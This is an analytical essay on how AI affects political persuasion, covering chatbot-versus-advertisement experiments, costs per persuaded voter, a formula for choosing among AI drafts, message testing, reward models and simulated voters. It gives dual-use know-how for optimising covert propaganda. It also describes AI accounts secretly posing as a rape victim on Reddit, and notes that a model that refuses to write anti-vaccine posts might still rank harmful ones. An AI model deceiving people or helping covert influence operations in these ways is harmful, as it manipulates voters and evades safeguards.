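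Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, objects that fractions of a pound may be poor evidence about real donations. That seems right, and the canvassers also worked by text message with strangers, which is not how most canvassers raise money. The result is better evidence that AI can beat professionals at making small requests by text chat than that it could replace them in door-to-door fundraising.

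*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the information prompt, which was very effective at changing opinions, was the weakest of eight at producing signatures. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the increase in signing came mostly from existing supporters.

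Conversations may therefore be more useful for getting sympathizers to act than the survey results suggest. A strategist would also have had little to add in the experiments, because all eight approaches raised signing by 16 to 24 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is probably getting people to engage at all.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A political campaign deciding whether to pay for conversations would compare them with what it already buys, mostly advertising. In two experiments published in 2025, chatbots were no more persuasive than videos. The first used the teacher's video on college tuition. In the second, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in a sample of 5,267 Americans.

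Newer models have been more persuasive than advertisements. In an August 2025 experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le found that conversations with four AI systems raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 and 5.9 points, but that comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to play. The researchers instead used the earlier study's result, adjusted for differences between the two samples. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least, both in this experiment and in a second one that November.

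The newer chatbots also wrote much more, typically 614 words per conversation in August 2025 and 757 in November, compared with fewer than 300 in the two earlier experiments, where the prompts stressed listening and building rapport. This fits the idea that writing more makes chatbots more persuasive, although the models had improved in other ways too. The chatbots also took up much more of people's time, while an advertisement had two thirds of the chatbot's effect on views about immigration in a minute or less.

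### Getting people to start talking

The researchers paid participants in all these experiments, so none of the experiments measures reach. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long, fact-heavy discussions that work best may also be the hardest to get people to have. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who agree to hear the other side out probably don't hold their opinions very strongly.

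Some evidence comes from people who weren't paid to take part. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts, some of which posed as a rape victim or a trauma counselor, did better than about 98% of human users. So AI can persuade people who aren't paid to engage with it, but these users had sought out opposing arguments, which most voters don't do.

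Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on the difficulty. The cost of persuading one voter is

cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on that person

The researchers ran a Facebook-style advertising campaign on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the AI. If 5 in 100 of those people change their minds and stay changed, as in the survey, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered that figure to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48. For an ordinary video advertisement, the researchers estimated $100 per persuaded voter, assuming a price of $50 per thousand views.

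That comparison favors the chatbot because the researchers assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, the lowest guess in their expert survey, while a chatbot keeps all of it. With the median guess of 14%, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs seven to ten times as much. It is fair to reduce the chatbot's effect by less, since someone who has chosen to start a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But not reducing it at all is hard to defend, especially as the people who came through Meta engaged less than the survey participants did.

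At the study's prices, the five people with the trade treaty would get between 14 and 21 new opponents for $1,000. They would also run out of willing people fairly soon. Fewer than 1% of the users who saw the $1 offer sent the chatbot two messages. When a Wisconsin group had an AI assistant text 1.1 million voters about a court election, a similar share answered, a little over 10,000 according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing their offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. They think even that may be too high, because people tend to trust a university's advertisement more than a campaign's.

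The best counterargument is that many people already talk to chatbots about politics without anyone paying them or advertising to them. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) estimates that 15% of US voters would look for election information from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral race who was torn about how to stop Spencer Pratt. She asked Claude, and it advised her to vote for Karen Bass. She had raised the question herself and was ready to act on the answer, which made her a very receptive audience for persuasion.

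But the company that runs the chatbot controls access to that audience. The five people with the trade treaty can't make Claude argue their case to strangers. They could build a chatbot, get people to use it, and slip the argument in. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks, with an effect of about one point. The voters who already consult chatbots matter much more if the persuader is the developer, a government that can put pressure on the developer, or, as Chen, Kalla and Le warn, a malicious group that gets control of the system. For any of these, the cost of starting a conversation is close to zero.

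## How much choosing among drafts can add, and how well people choose

With posts, articles and advertisements, unlike conversations, a campaign can have AI write a hundred versions and publish one. A short formula shows how much that freedom is worth:

expected effect of the chosen draft = μ + *r* × σ × *m*(*k*)

Here μ is the drafts' average persuasive effect in percentage points, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of their true effects, and *k* is the number of drafts. A judge, either a person or a model, scores every draft, and *r* is the correlation between those scores and the true effects. Guessing gives an *r* of 0, and ranking the drafts perfectly gives an *r* of 1. The term *m*(*k*) is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of *k* random draws from a bell curve typically lies. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

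The winning draft scores about *m*(*k*) standard deviations above the judge's average, partly because it is better and partly because of the judge's error. When scores and effects both follow bell curves, the fraction *r* of that lead is real. With five drafts and an *r* of 0.3, the winner's score is typically 1.16 standard deviations above average, but its true effect is only 0.35 standard deviations above average. Since random choice yields μ and perfect choice yields μ + σ × *m*(*k*), *r* is also the share of the possible gain that the judge captures.

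Real campaigns depart from the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes independent drafts, but a hundred rewordings of one argument offer far less choice than a hundred separate drafts. It holds *r* fixed, but a person probably judges the hundredth draft less carefully than the fifth. It also assumes that the campaign publishes only the best draft, while an operation with hundreds of fake accounts needs many posts. If that operation publishes the best quarter of its drafts, *m*(*k*) is replaced by 1.27, the average of the top quarter of a bell curve in standard deviations above the mean, however many drafts it has. The operation then gains about as much as an advertiser who picks the best of six.

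### The spread among real advertisements

The best evidence on μ and σ comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns on about 500,000 respondents. All the advertisements promoted Democrats or attacked Republicans. In each experiment, some people watched one of the campaign's advertisements and others watched a public service video, such as one about texting while driving. Most then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment of this type that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

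Only a few hundred people saw each advertisement, so chance explains some of the differences between the results. Hewitt and colleagues estimated this chance variation and removed it, which left the spread of the true effects. In 2018 the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points, with a spread of 1.5. The average was 1.2 points with a spread of 0.5 in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points with a spread of 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. Across these elections, the spread was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50% more persuasive than average were not unusual.

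These spreads include differences between races as well as between advertisements in the same race, but a campaign can choose only among its own advertisements. Within single experiments, the spreads were a little smaller, at about 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The estimates are also uncertain. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the margin of error on the overall spread runs from zero to 0.85, so the advertisements in those races may hardly have differed.

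### What more drafts and better judgment are worth

The middle case, with an average effect of 1.2 points and a spread of 0.5, gives these expected effects for the chosen draft:

| Judge's *r* | Best of 5 drafts | Best of 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| 0.7 | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.78 | 2.45 |

Going from five drafts to a hundred adds about 0.07 points when *r* is 0.1. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.7 with the same five drafts adds about 0.35 points, five times as much. Because *m*(*k*) grows more and more slowly, the weak judge would need more than a quadrillion drafts to match the strong judge's pick from five. With the smaller within-experiment spread, the two gains shrink to about 0.05 and 0.26 points, but their ratio is the same.

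Extra drafts therefore add little unless a person or system chooses well among them. A judge with an *r* of 0.7 gains 0.47 points from the extra 95 drafts, seven times what the weak judge gains.

For the five people with the trade treaty, an average message produces 400 new opponents. If the spread is again half the average, picking from five drafts with an *r* of 0.1 adds about 23 opponents, and picking from a hundred adds about 50. Reading the 95 extra drafts takes roughly three quarters of an hour and adds about 27 opponents. Picking from five with an *r* of 0.7 adds about 163.

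### Measuring a judge

Studies often report how frequently someone picks the better of two messages instead of reporting *r*. If scores and effects follow bell curves, and *p* is the share of pairs the judge gets right, then

*r* = sin(π × (*p* − 0.5))

with the angle in radians. A judge who is right 53% of the time has an *r* of about 0.1. Being right 60% of the time gives 0.3, and 75% gives 0.7. The gap between the weak and strong judges in the worked example is therefore the gap between a person who is right slightly more than half the time and one who is right three times out of four.

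The correlation between a judge's scores and the drafts' quality has to be measured among the drafts the judge is choosing from, or it will overstate how well the judge chooses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four AI answers to each of 5,000 user requests and compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but 0.27 among answers to the same request. GPT-5 could partly tell which requests had led to good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same request.

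GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. The formula predicts 27%, and the shortfall is probably because GPT-5 gave two thirds of the pairs identical scores. An estimate based on the overall correlation would have been more than twice the actual gain. The same mistake is possible with political messages. Someone who knows that messages change voters' views more on obscure issues than on familiar ones could predict effects fairly well across 20 issues without knowing which of two messages about student debt works better.

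### How well professionals predict

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested whether people can tell strong messages from weak ones. They collected 172 short messages that advocates and politicians had used on 21 issues, including marijuana legalization, student debt and border security. They measured each message's effect in a survey of 23,167 people. Some read messages on three issues, and a control group read none. Then they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects.

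According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop messages. Yet they and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public greatly overestimated how much the messages would move people, while practitioners had more realistic expectations. After the researchers allowed for that difference, practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. Kalla concludes in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) that people who write persuasive political language have "fairly poor intuitions" about what persuades.

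If "barely better than chance" means picking the better of two messages 52 to 55 times out of 100, *r* is between about 0.06 and 0.16. The weak judge in the worked example has an *r* close to this, and adds around 5% to a message's effect by choosing among five drafts.

The practitioners may be somewhat better than that. The survey had only about 390 observations per message, even counting the control group, so the measured effects contain a lot of chance variation that nobody could have predicted. If half the variation in measured effects is noise, a measured *r* of 0.1 corresponds to a true *r* of about 0.14, which would still make the practitioners weak judges.

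One explanation for the poor predictions, which Stafford argues for in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, is that young, highly political campaign staffers mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. He also reports from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners disagreed with one another about which messages would work. This suggests that they had no common expertise, or even a shared wrong theory that a campaign could have corrected.

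Disagreement does have one advantage, which is that averaging several people's scores cancels some of their separate mistakes. If each of *n* judges has the same *r*, and the correlation between any two judges' scores is ρ, the average score has a correlation with the true effects of

*r* × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared pairs of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive only 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. The same conversion as before gives a ρ of about 0.19. Twenty such judges with an *r* of 0.1 each would together reach about 0.21, and adding more judges could not raise that above 0.23. A panel could thus roughly double what a single weak judge adds, but it would have to do twenty times the reading. This estimate is rough because it combines one study's raters with another's practitioners.

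Some experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect mask-wearing among Republicans and among Democrats. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, although every group overestimated the messages' effects. But a forecaster can be more accurate just by expecting smaller effects from every message, which was the practitioners' advantage over the public in the study by Broockman and colleagues. That helps in deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost but not in picking a draft, because subtracting two points from every forecast doesn't change the ranking.

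### Rules about what persuades

A campaign might hope to replace intuition with rules, such as "go negative" or "use ordinary people as messengers". Hewitt and colleagues checked many such rules against their archive. Student assistants rated the advertisements on about thirty characteristics that scholars or campaign professionals consider important, including tone, messenger, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, use of facts, explicit requests to vote for the candidate, production value and pushiness.

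The researchers had 39 opportunities to find a characteristic that made a significant difference in the same direction in every type of election they compared, and they found one. In 2020, pushier advertisements improved people's opinion of the candidate more in both the presidential race and down-ballot races, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. Pushiness was also among the qualities on which the assistants agreed least, so even this rule would be hard to apply. High production value, the closest item on the list to aesthetic judgment, was not a consistent predictor either.

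The main characteristics together explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. The upper figure corresponds to a respectable *r* of about 0.57, but the researchers fitted their model to results they already had, and a campaign has to choose before it has any. Characteristics that went with stronger effects in the 2018 races did not do so in the 2020 races, so a strategist who followed the 2018 results would have relied on the wrong characteristics in 2020. Voters interpret an advertisement in light of everything else they have recently heard, and that changes from one election to the next.

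Anyone who writes a rule into an AI model's instructions has the same problem. In the British conversation experiments, prompts built on two well-regarded persuasion techniques did worse than a plain request to be persuasive.

### Weeding out failures and ranking sound drafts

A professional had judged each of the messages discussed so far fit to publish. AI drafts can also fail outright, and removing those is a different task from picking a favourite.

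In the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, when a reader removed the two AI articles that never made the intended claim, agreement rose from 43.5% to 45.6%, and the remaining gap to the human-written originals was no longer statistically significant. To lower the average that much, the two articles must have scored about 19 points below the others on their topics, which means they persuaded hardly anyone. To spot them, the reader only had to understand English and know what the article was supposed to argue, and didn't need a feel for the audience.

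This kind of check helps more when drafts fail more often. If a share *q* of drafts fails and the failures have no effect, removing them raises the average effect by *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). With two failures in 18 drafts, the rise is 12.5%, close to the 11% that Goldstein and colleagues observed. With one failure in 100, it is only 1%. By 2024 the largest models were getting full marks on basic checks of this kind, so a human check for outright failures adds less with each generation of models.

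Better instructions are a substitute for checking. The improved instructions in the same experiment raised agreement to 46.4%, slightly more than weeding did. A propagandist also has to improve the instructions only once, but would need someone to weed every new batch.

Ranking drafts that all make their point is much harder than spotting a failed one, because the differences are smaller. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 compared two answers directly and chose correctly 94% of the time when the gap in quality was large, but 66% of the time when it was small. The experiment tested a model rating answers, but accuracy should fall in the same way for people judging propaganda. A failed article and a sound one may differ by 19 points, while two sound campaign videos often differ by less than one.

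Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test of ranking. In their smoking ban experiment, 300 people who already supported the ban each read five messages, drawn at random from 50 that GPT-3 had written, and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. New participants then read the chosen messages, which raised support by 1.45 points more than unselected AI messages did. In the assault weapons experiment, the gain was 0.52 points. Combining the two experiments gives a gain of 0.94 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88 and a *p*-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

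This result is compatible with almost any view of human judgment. The unselected messages moved opinion by about 2.7 points on average. If their spread was half of that, as in the advertising archive, a perfect judge choosing from five would add about 1.6 points. A gain of 0.94 would then imply an *r* of about 0.6, far above what the practitioners achieved, but the margin of error runs from no gain to more than a perfect judge could add. Untrained people probably don't rank messages that much better than professionals do. If the gain is real, a more likely explanation is that some of the 50 drafts were plainly weak and the readers avoided them.

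In the GPT-3 propaganda study, the best of the three AI articles on each topic, written with improved instructions, brought agreement to 52.7%, compared with 47.4% for the originals. The researchers identified the best articles from the survey results, so the gain didn't come from anyone's judgment. It shows roughly what a perfect judge could have added, and overstates even that, because an article can come first partly by luck. Taken at face value, the 6.3-point gain from choosing the best article implies a spread of about 7.4 points among the articles, or a third of their average effect. Relative to the average, that is no wider than the spread among campaign advertisements.

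*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested public health messages early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants rated many short messages, and several scored as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then ran experiments with four messages. All four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than seeing no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message over three studies. An appeal to reciprocity had looked promising, but it had no significant effect when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. They suggest that the earlier result was a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in between.

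People can also err in different directions when they sort good messages from bad. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts about ways to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. A sensitive forecaster recognizes most of the interventions that work, and a specific one recognizes most of those that don't. Sensitivity was valuable when drafts were expensive and good ones were hard to replace. A campaign with unlimited AI drafts has more use for specificity, because it can easily replace a good draft it rejects, while sending a bad one wastes the audience's attention. If the finding carries over to political messages, AI generation makes the practitioners' strength less important. High sensitivity is also easy to achieve, since a forecaster who expects everything to work will never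 miss a success.

### Judgment beyond the choice of draft

A campaign professional could fairly object that this evidence doesn't reflect the job. The practitioners in the prediction study judged other people's messages, each a few sentences long, with nothing at stake. A consultant on a real campaign knows the candidate, reads the polls, watches focus groups and revises a script many times. The consultant's skill might lie in that revision and not be visible in unaided guesses. But if the skill rested on a general sense of what moves voters, the most experienced practitioners should have predicted better than the least experienced, and they did not.

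The advertising archive has a related limitation, because it contains only advertisements that campaigns chose to produce. Professionals had presumably rejected many ideas before Swayable tested anything, and the remaining differences may be ones that nobody could see. If they had correctly rejected the worse half of their ideas, the spread among the survivors would be only 60% of the original, so a spread of 0.5 points would imply an original spread of 0.83. Rejecting that half would also have raised the average effect by about 0.7 points, more than any judge in the worked example gains from five drafts. The archive can't show whether anything like this happened. The consultants whose messages were compared with GPT-4's give little sign of it, since their messages were no better, but they were working quickly and in an unfamiliar format.

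Judgment also shapes the brief, which sets what the drafts should argue. In the formula, a better brief raises μ, the average of all the drafts, even if no one can tell the good drafts from the bad. In *The Four Biggest Myths About Political Persuasion*, Thompson interviewed Broockman, who had worked with Kalla to test hundreds of messages about Donald Trump during the 2020 presidential race. None of them worked, while messages for and against Joe Biden were much more effective. Broockman's explanation is that voters had already heard about Trump for years and knew less about Biden. If he is right, using AI to write more attacks on Trump and then picking the best ones would have added little.

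This case supports the view that strategic decisions matter more than wording, but gives less support to the view that strategists make those decisions well. Many Democrats thought attacking Trump was the obvious thing to do, and it took experiments to show otherwise. Broockman says tests in the 2024 race found the same pattern, with attacks on Trump winning no votes for Kamala Harris and information about Harris winning some. A strategist who knew the 2020 result could have applied it four years later, so a broad lesson about which candidate voters already know may apply better from one election to the next than a rule about tone or messenger.

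The formula also leaves out the choice of when to run an advertisement. Broockman says that a campaign's outreach has large effects in August and smaller ones by November, when voters have heard more. In the archive, this pattern holds for opinions of the candidate but not for vote choice. An average advertisement run at a good moment could persuade more voters than a campaign's best advertisement run too late, although an effect in August also has longer to fade before the election.

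Some of the most valuable judgments prevent losses that an average effect does not capture. A post with the wrong slang can expose a whole network of fake accounts, and an offensive advertisement can become a major news story. Catching one such draft in a thousand is worth more than the formula implies, because the formula measures only opinion among people who read the message, not what happens to the campaign afterwards. None of the experiments on choosing drafts measured this benefit, and it may be the strongest reason for a covert operation to keep a person in the process.

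The formula also covers only people who have already seen the message. Reach varies far more than persuasive effect, so a judge with slight skill at predicting what gets noticed could help more than one with the same skill at predicting what persuades. Suppose the logarithm of reach follows a bell curve wide enough for a post in the top 1% to reach about 30 times as many people as the median post. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with that logarithm, the judge's pick from five drafts would reach about 18% more people than the average draft. The same correlation adds only 5% to persuasive effect in the middle case. These experiments could not test whether people have even that much skill at predicting attention, because the researchers paid the participants to read.

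## Replacing judgment with testing and prediction

People rank persuasive messages so poorly that a campaign may do better not to rely on their judgment. It can test its drafts on a sample of voters, train a model on the results of past conversations, or have a language model predict how an audience will react. Any of these methods can replace the human judge in the selection formula. How useful each one is depends on its price and its *r*, the correlation between its scores and the drafts' true effects.

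### Message tests

A message test is a survey experiment in which each respondent sees, at random, one of a campaign's finished drafts or a placebo. The campaign then runs the draft with the largest estimated effect.

The ranking is only as good as the sample is large. Let σ be the spread of the drafts' true effects, *n* the number of people who see each draft, and *s* the standard deviation of their answers after allowing for what party and background predict. Then

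*r* = σ ÷ √(σ² + *s*² ÷ *n*)

The placebo group doesn't affect *r* because an error in its average shifts every draft's estimate equally. Suppose σ is 0.5 points, as in the 2020 races below the presidency, and *s* is 25 points on a 100-point scale. Then *r* is about 0.35 with 350 people per draft, about the average for those races in the archive of campaign experiments, and 0.7 with 2,500. The political practitioners in the prediction study had an *r* of around 0.1, so choosing drafts with even the smaller test should work better than relying on an experienced strategist.

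Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much a campaign should spend on testing advertisements. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that $200 of untested advertising wins one net vote. For media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, they varied the number of advertisements and respondents and simulated 10,000 tests of each combination. In each simulation, the campaign spent the rest of its budget on the advertisement that did best in the test.

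When the spread of the advertisements' effects was half the average effect, as in the archive, the best plan spent 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing advertisements. The best share rose to 13% to 17% when the spread was as large as the average, and fell to zero when the advertisements were almost equally persuasive.

Testing helped richer campaigns more. It added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would otherwise have won, an increase of 32%, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would otherwise have won, an increase of 61%. A test costs the same however many people later see the winning advertisement, so a campaign that can show it to millions gets more for its money. A richer campaign can also afford to test more advertisements on more people. If both campaigns spent 12% of their budgets on testing, the smaller one's winning advertisement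 would be about 50% more persuasive than an average advertisement and the larger one's about 80%. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections.

The five people with the trade treaty would be better off not testing. At $2.50 each, $1,000 buys 400 respondents, or 80 for each of five drafts. If the drafts' effects have a spread of 0.25 points, half their average, the test's *r* is only about 0.09, and testing adds about 21 opponents of the treaty. Spending the same money on advertising adds 40. The first worked example assumed that a $1,000 test would raise the effect from 0.5 to 0.6 points, but that improvement would take about 6,750 respondents and cost roughly $17,000. If a campaign buys all its reach at a constant price, a test of that size pays for itself only when the total budget exceeds about $100,000.

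In the simulations, five advertisements cost $75,000 to produce and $31,250 to test on 2,500 people each. If AI made them for almost nothing, the total would fall by about 70%, and much smaller campaigns could afford to test. AI drafting and testing are therefore worth more together than separately, provided that the AI drafts differ from one another as much as professional advertisements do.

Tests measure what people say in a survey a few minutes after watching an advertisement, but campaigns care about votes, and a larger sample can't fix this mismatch. The simulations assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, because testing it would require measuring many advertisements in the field. Some advertisements might also lose their effect faster than others. If survey effects and real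 effects had a correlation of only 0.5 among a campaign's drafts, a test with an *r* of 0.7 for survey effects would have an *r* of 0.35 for real effects.

Somewhat reassuringly, Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the ones that did better the first time tended to do better the second. They also cite a review in which the messages that persuaded best in surveys tended to have the largest effects on behaviour. Campaigns seem convinced that testing works. The testing company Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest US House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022.

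### Reward models

A campaign can't survey people about a reply in the middle of a conversation, but it can train a reward model on past results to predict which of several replies will persuade most. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o. This reward model learned to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted opinion change without anyone reading the candidates.

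Using the reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open-weight Llama models. The smaller, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop. The reward model could not, because the researchers had trained it through OpenAI's service, so a propagandist who copied this design would still depend on OpenAI, which could cut off access.

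The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models, training them further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance. One plausible reason for the small gain is that a conversation often succeeds because the person was easy to persuade, so the model copies replies that had little to do with the result. The reward model learned from both failures and successes, which gave it a better chance of telling them apart.

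Frontier models, the most advanced ones from the large companies, gained much less. Choosing among 12 replies made no difference in one experiment, and choosing among 20 added 0.80 points in the next. The combined gain was 0.63 points, about 6% of a typical effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. In the selection formula, the gain is proportional to the spread, so if the reward model ranked both groups' replies equally well, the smaller gain would mean that the frontier models' replies varied only a little over a quarter as much as the Llama models'. But the reward model may also have been worse at ranking replies that were all competent, just as GPT-5 was worse at ranking close pairs in Landesberg's experiment. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

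The researchers think their method understates what reward models can do, because it chose only among replies to a single prompt, and replies to different prompts would vary more. But the study's information prompt gave a similar gain and required no training data. The reward model probably learned, in part, to favor informative replies too, since the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation when it chose their replies. The share of their claims that were accurate also fell by 2.2 percentage points.

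### Language models as forecasters

The cheapest substitute for human judgment requires no new data from people. A researcher gives a language model a description of an imaginary respondent, the message and a survey question, and records the model's answer. The researcher repeats this for a representative set of imaginary people, with and without the message, and compares the answers to predict the message's effect. Researchers call these imaginary people silicon samples or simulated audiences.

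*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. The final version in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. It also did well on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, which makes it less likely that it was just recalling the answers. Open-weight models did well too, so a propagandist would not need a company's permission to make such forecasts.

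GPT-4's high correlation of 0.85 may overstate how well it ranks messages on the same subject, because it pools 70 experiments on different subjects. The Nature paper's second archive provides a closer test, with 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same goal. GPT-4's correlations there were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts may not help a campaign much, given how poorly the political practitioners did, but pooled forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones, and using GPT-4 doesn't require recruiting a panel.

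GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the paper. Like the human overestimates, this error matters for deciding whether a campaign is worth running but not for choosing a draft. Bickley adds that averaging the AI and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. He also says GPT-4 predicted the answers of white and Republican Americans somewhat better than those of others.

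The same paper tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off Covid vaccines. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone find the most harmful existing ones. Safeguards that check only what a model writes would miss this use.

Other researchers have found the same strengths and weaknesses. *The AI interviewer* reports a study in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another, as when a message works on one kind of person but not on another. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), AI predicted the results of 276 real-world experiments with 78% accuracy, but did worse on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical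 dilemmas, subjects that political propaganda often relies on.

In the most recent test, which is about foreign policy, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*) had GPT-4o play the participants in three earlier experiments. One of these tested whether people think less of a peace proposal when it comes from an adversary. The simulated participants reacted in the same direction as the real ones in all three experiments when they decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. The sizes of the simulated effects were less reliable, and Zhu and colleagues recommend simulation only for deciding which treatments are worth testing on people.

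Correctly predicting the direction of a message's effect does little to help a campaign choose among drafts. Nearly all of them push opinion the intended way, so a forecaster that predicts only direction gives them the same score.

### Where simulated voters go wrong

In studies of opinion change, simulated voters often change their minds too easily. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 open-weight models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 real participants. The participants had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen what other people thought, and had a chance to change their answers. The models changed their answers more than the participants did, and 11 of the 12 were more inclined to follow the group. The models' initial answers were also a poor match, with even the best model's having a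 correlation of only 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating.

If simulated voters give in to almost any argument, weak drafts look nearly as good as strong ones, and a campaign could end up relying on a nearly random ranking. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found evidence of a similar problem in conversations. They asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their views, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary simulated targets did not follow these patterns, and they responded even to a deliberately naive persuader.

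Moore and colleagues then built a different simulated target, which keeps a network of related beliefs and adjusts their probabilities after each argument. The naive persuader did not sway it. On a 100-point scale of how human the targets' behaviour seemed, it scored 81, real people 80 and the ordinary simulation 65, although a language model did the scoring. Switching simulations also changed which of several frontier models was most persuasive. A campaign that tested chatbots on a poor simulation could therefore pick one that is not the best at persuading real people.

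Telling a model which party its imaginary voter supports can make its answers a caricature of that party's voters. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) had six small open-weight models play left-wing and right-wing users and rate how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets without propaganda techniques, both groups averaged about 3.4 out of 5. For tweets with techniques such as name-calling or appeals to fear, the left-wing users averaged 2.4 and the right-wing users 3.4. The study didn't ask real partisans, so it doesn't show whether they differ that much, and endorsing a tweet is not the same as changing one's mind.

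Accuracy also varies by subject. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), Ku gave three open-weight models some of each respondent's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the rest. The models predicted 67% of answers correctly on attitudes to parties but only 23% on sovereignty. A foreign propagandist interested in Taiwan would presumably care most about sovereignty.

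Running a larger simulation doesn't fix these problems. A real survey gets more accurate with more respondents because individual quirks cancel out. All of a model's simulated respondents share its errors, so simulating a million of them can produce a precise but wrong estimate. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, notes that simulated answers also vary too little, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Analysts can also mislead themselves by trying different models and prompts until the result looks right, a danger that *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines.

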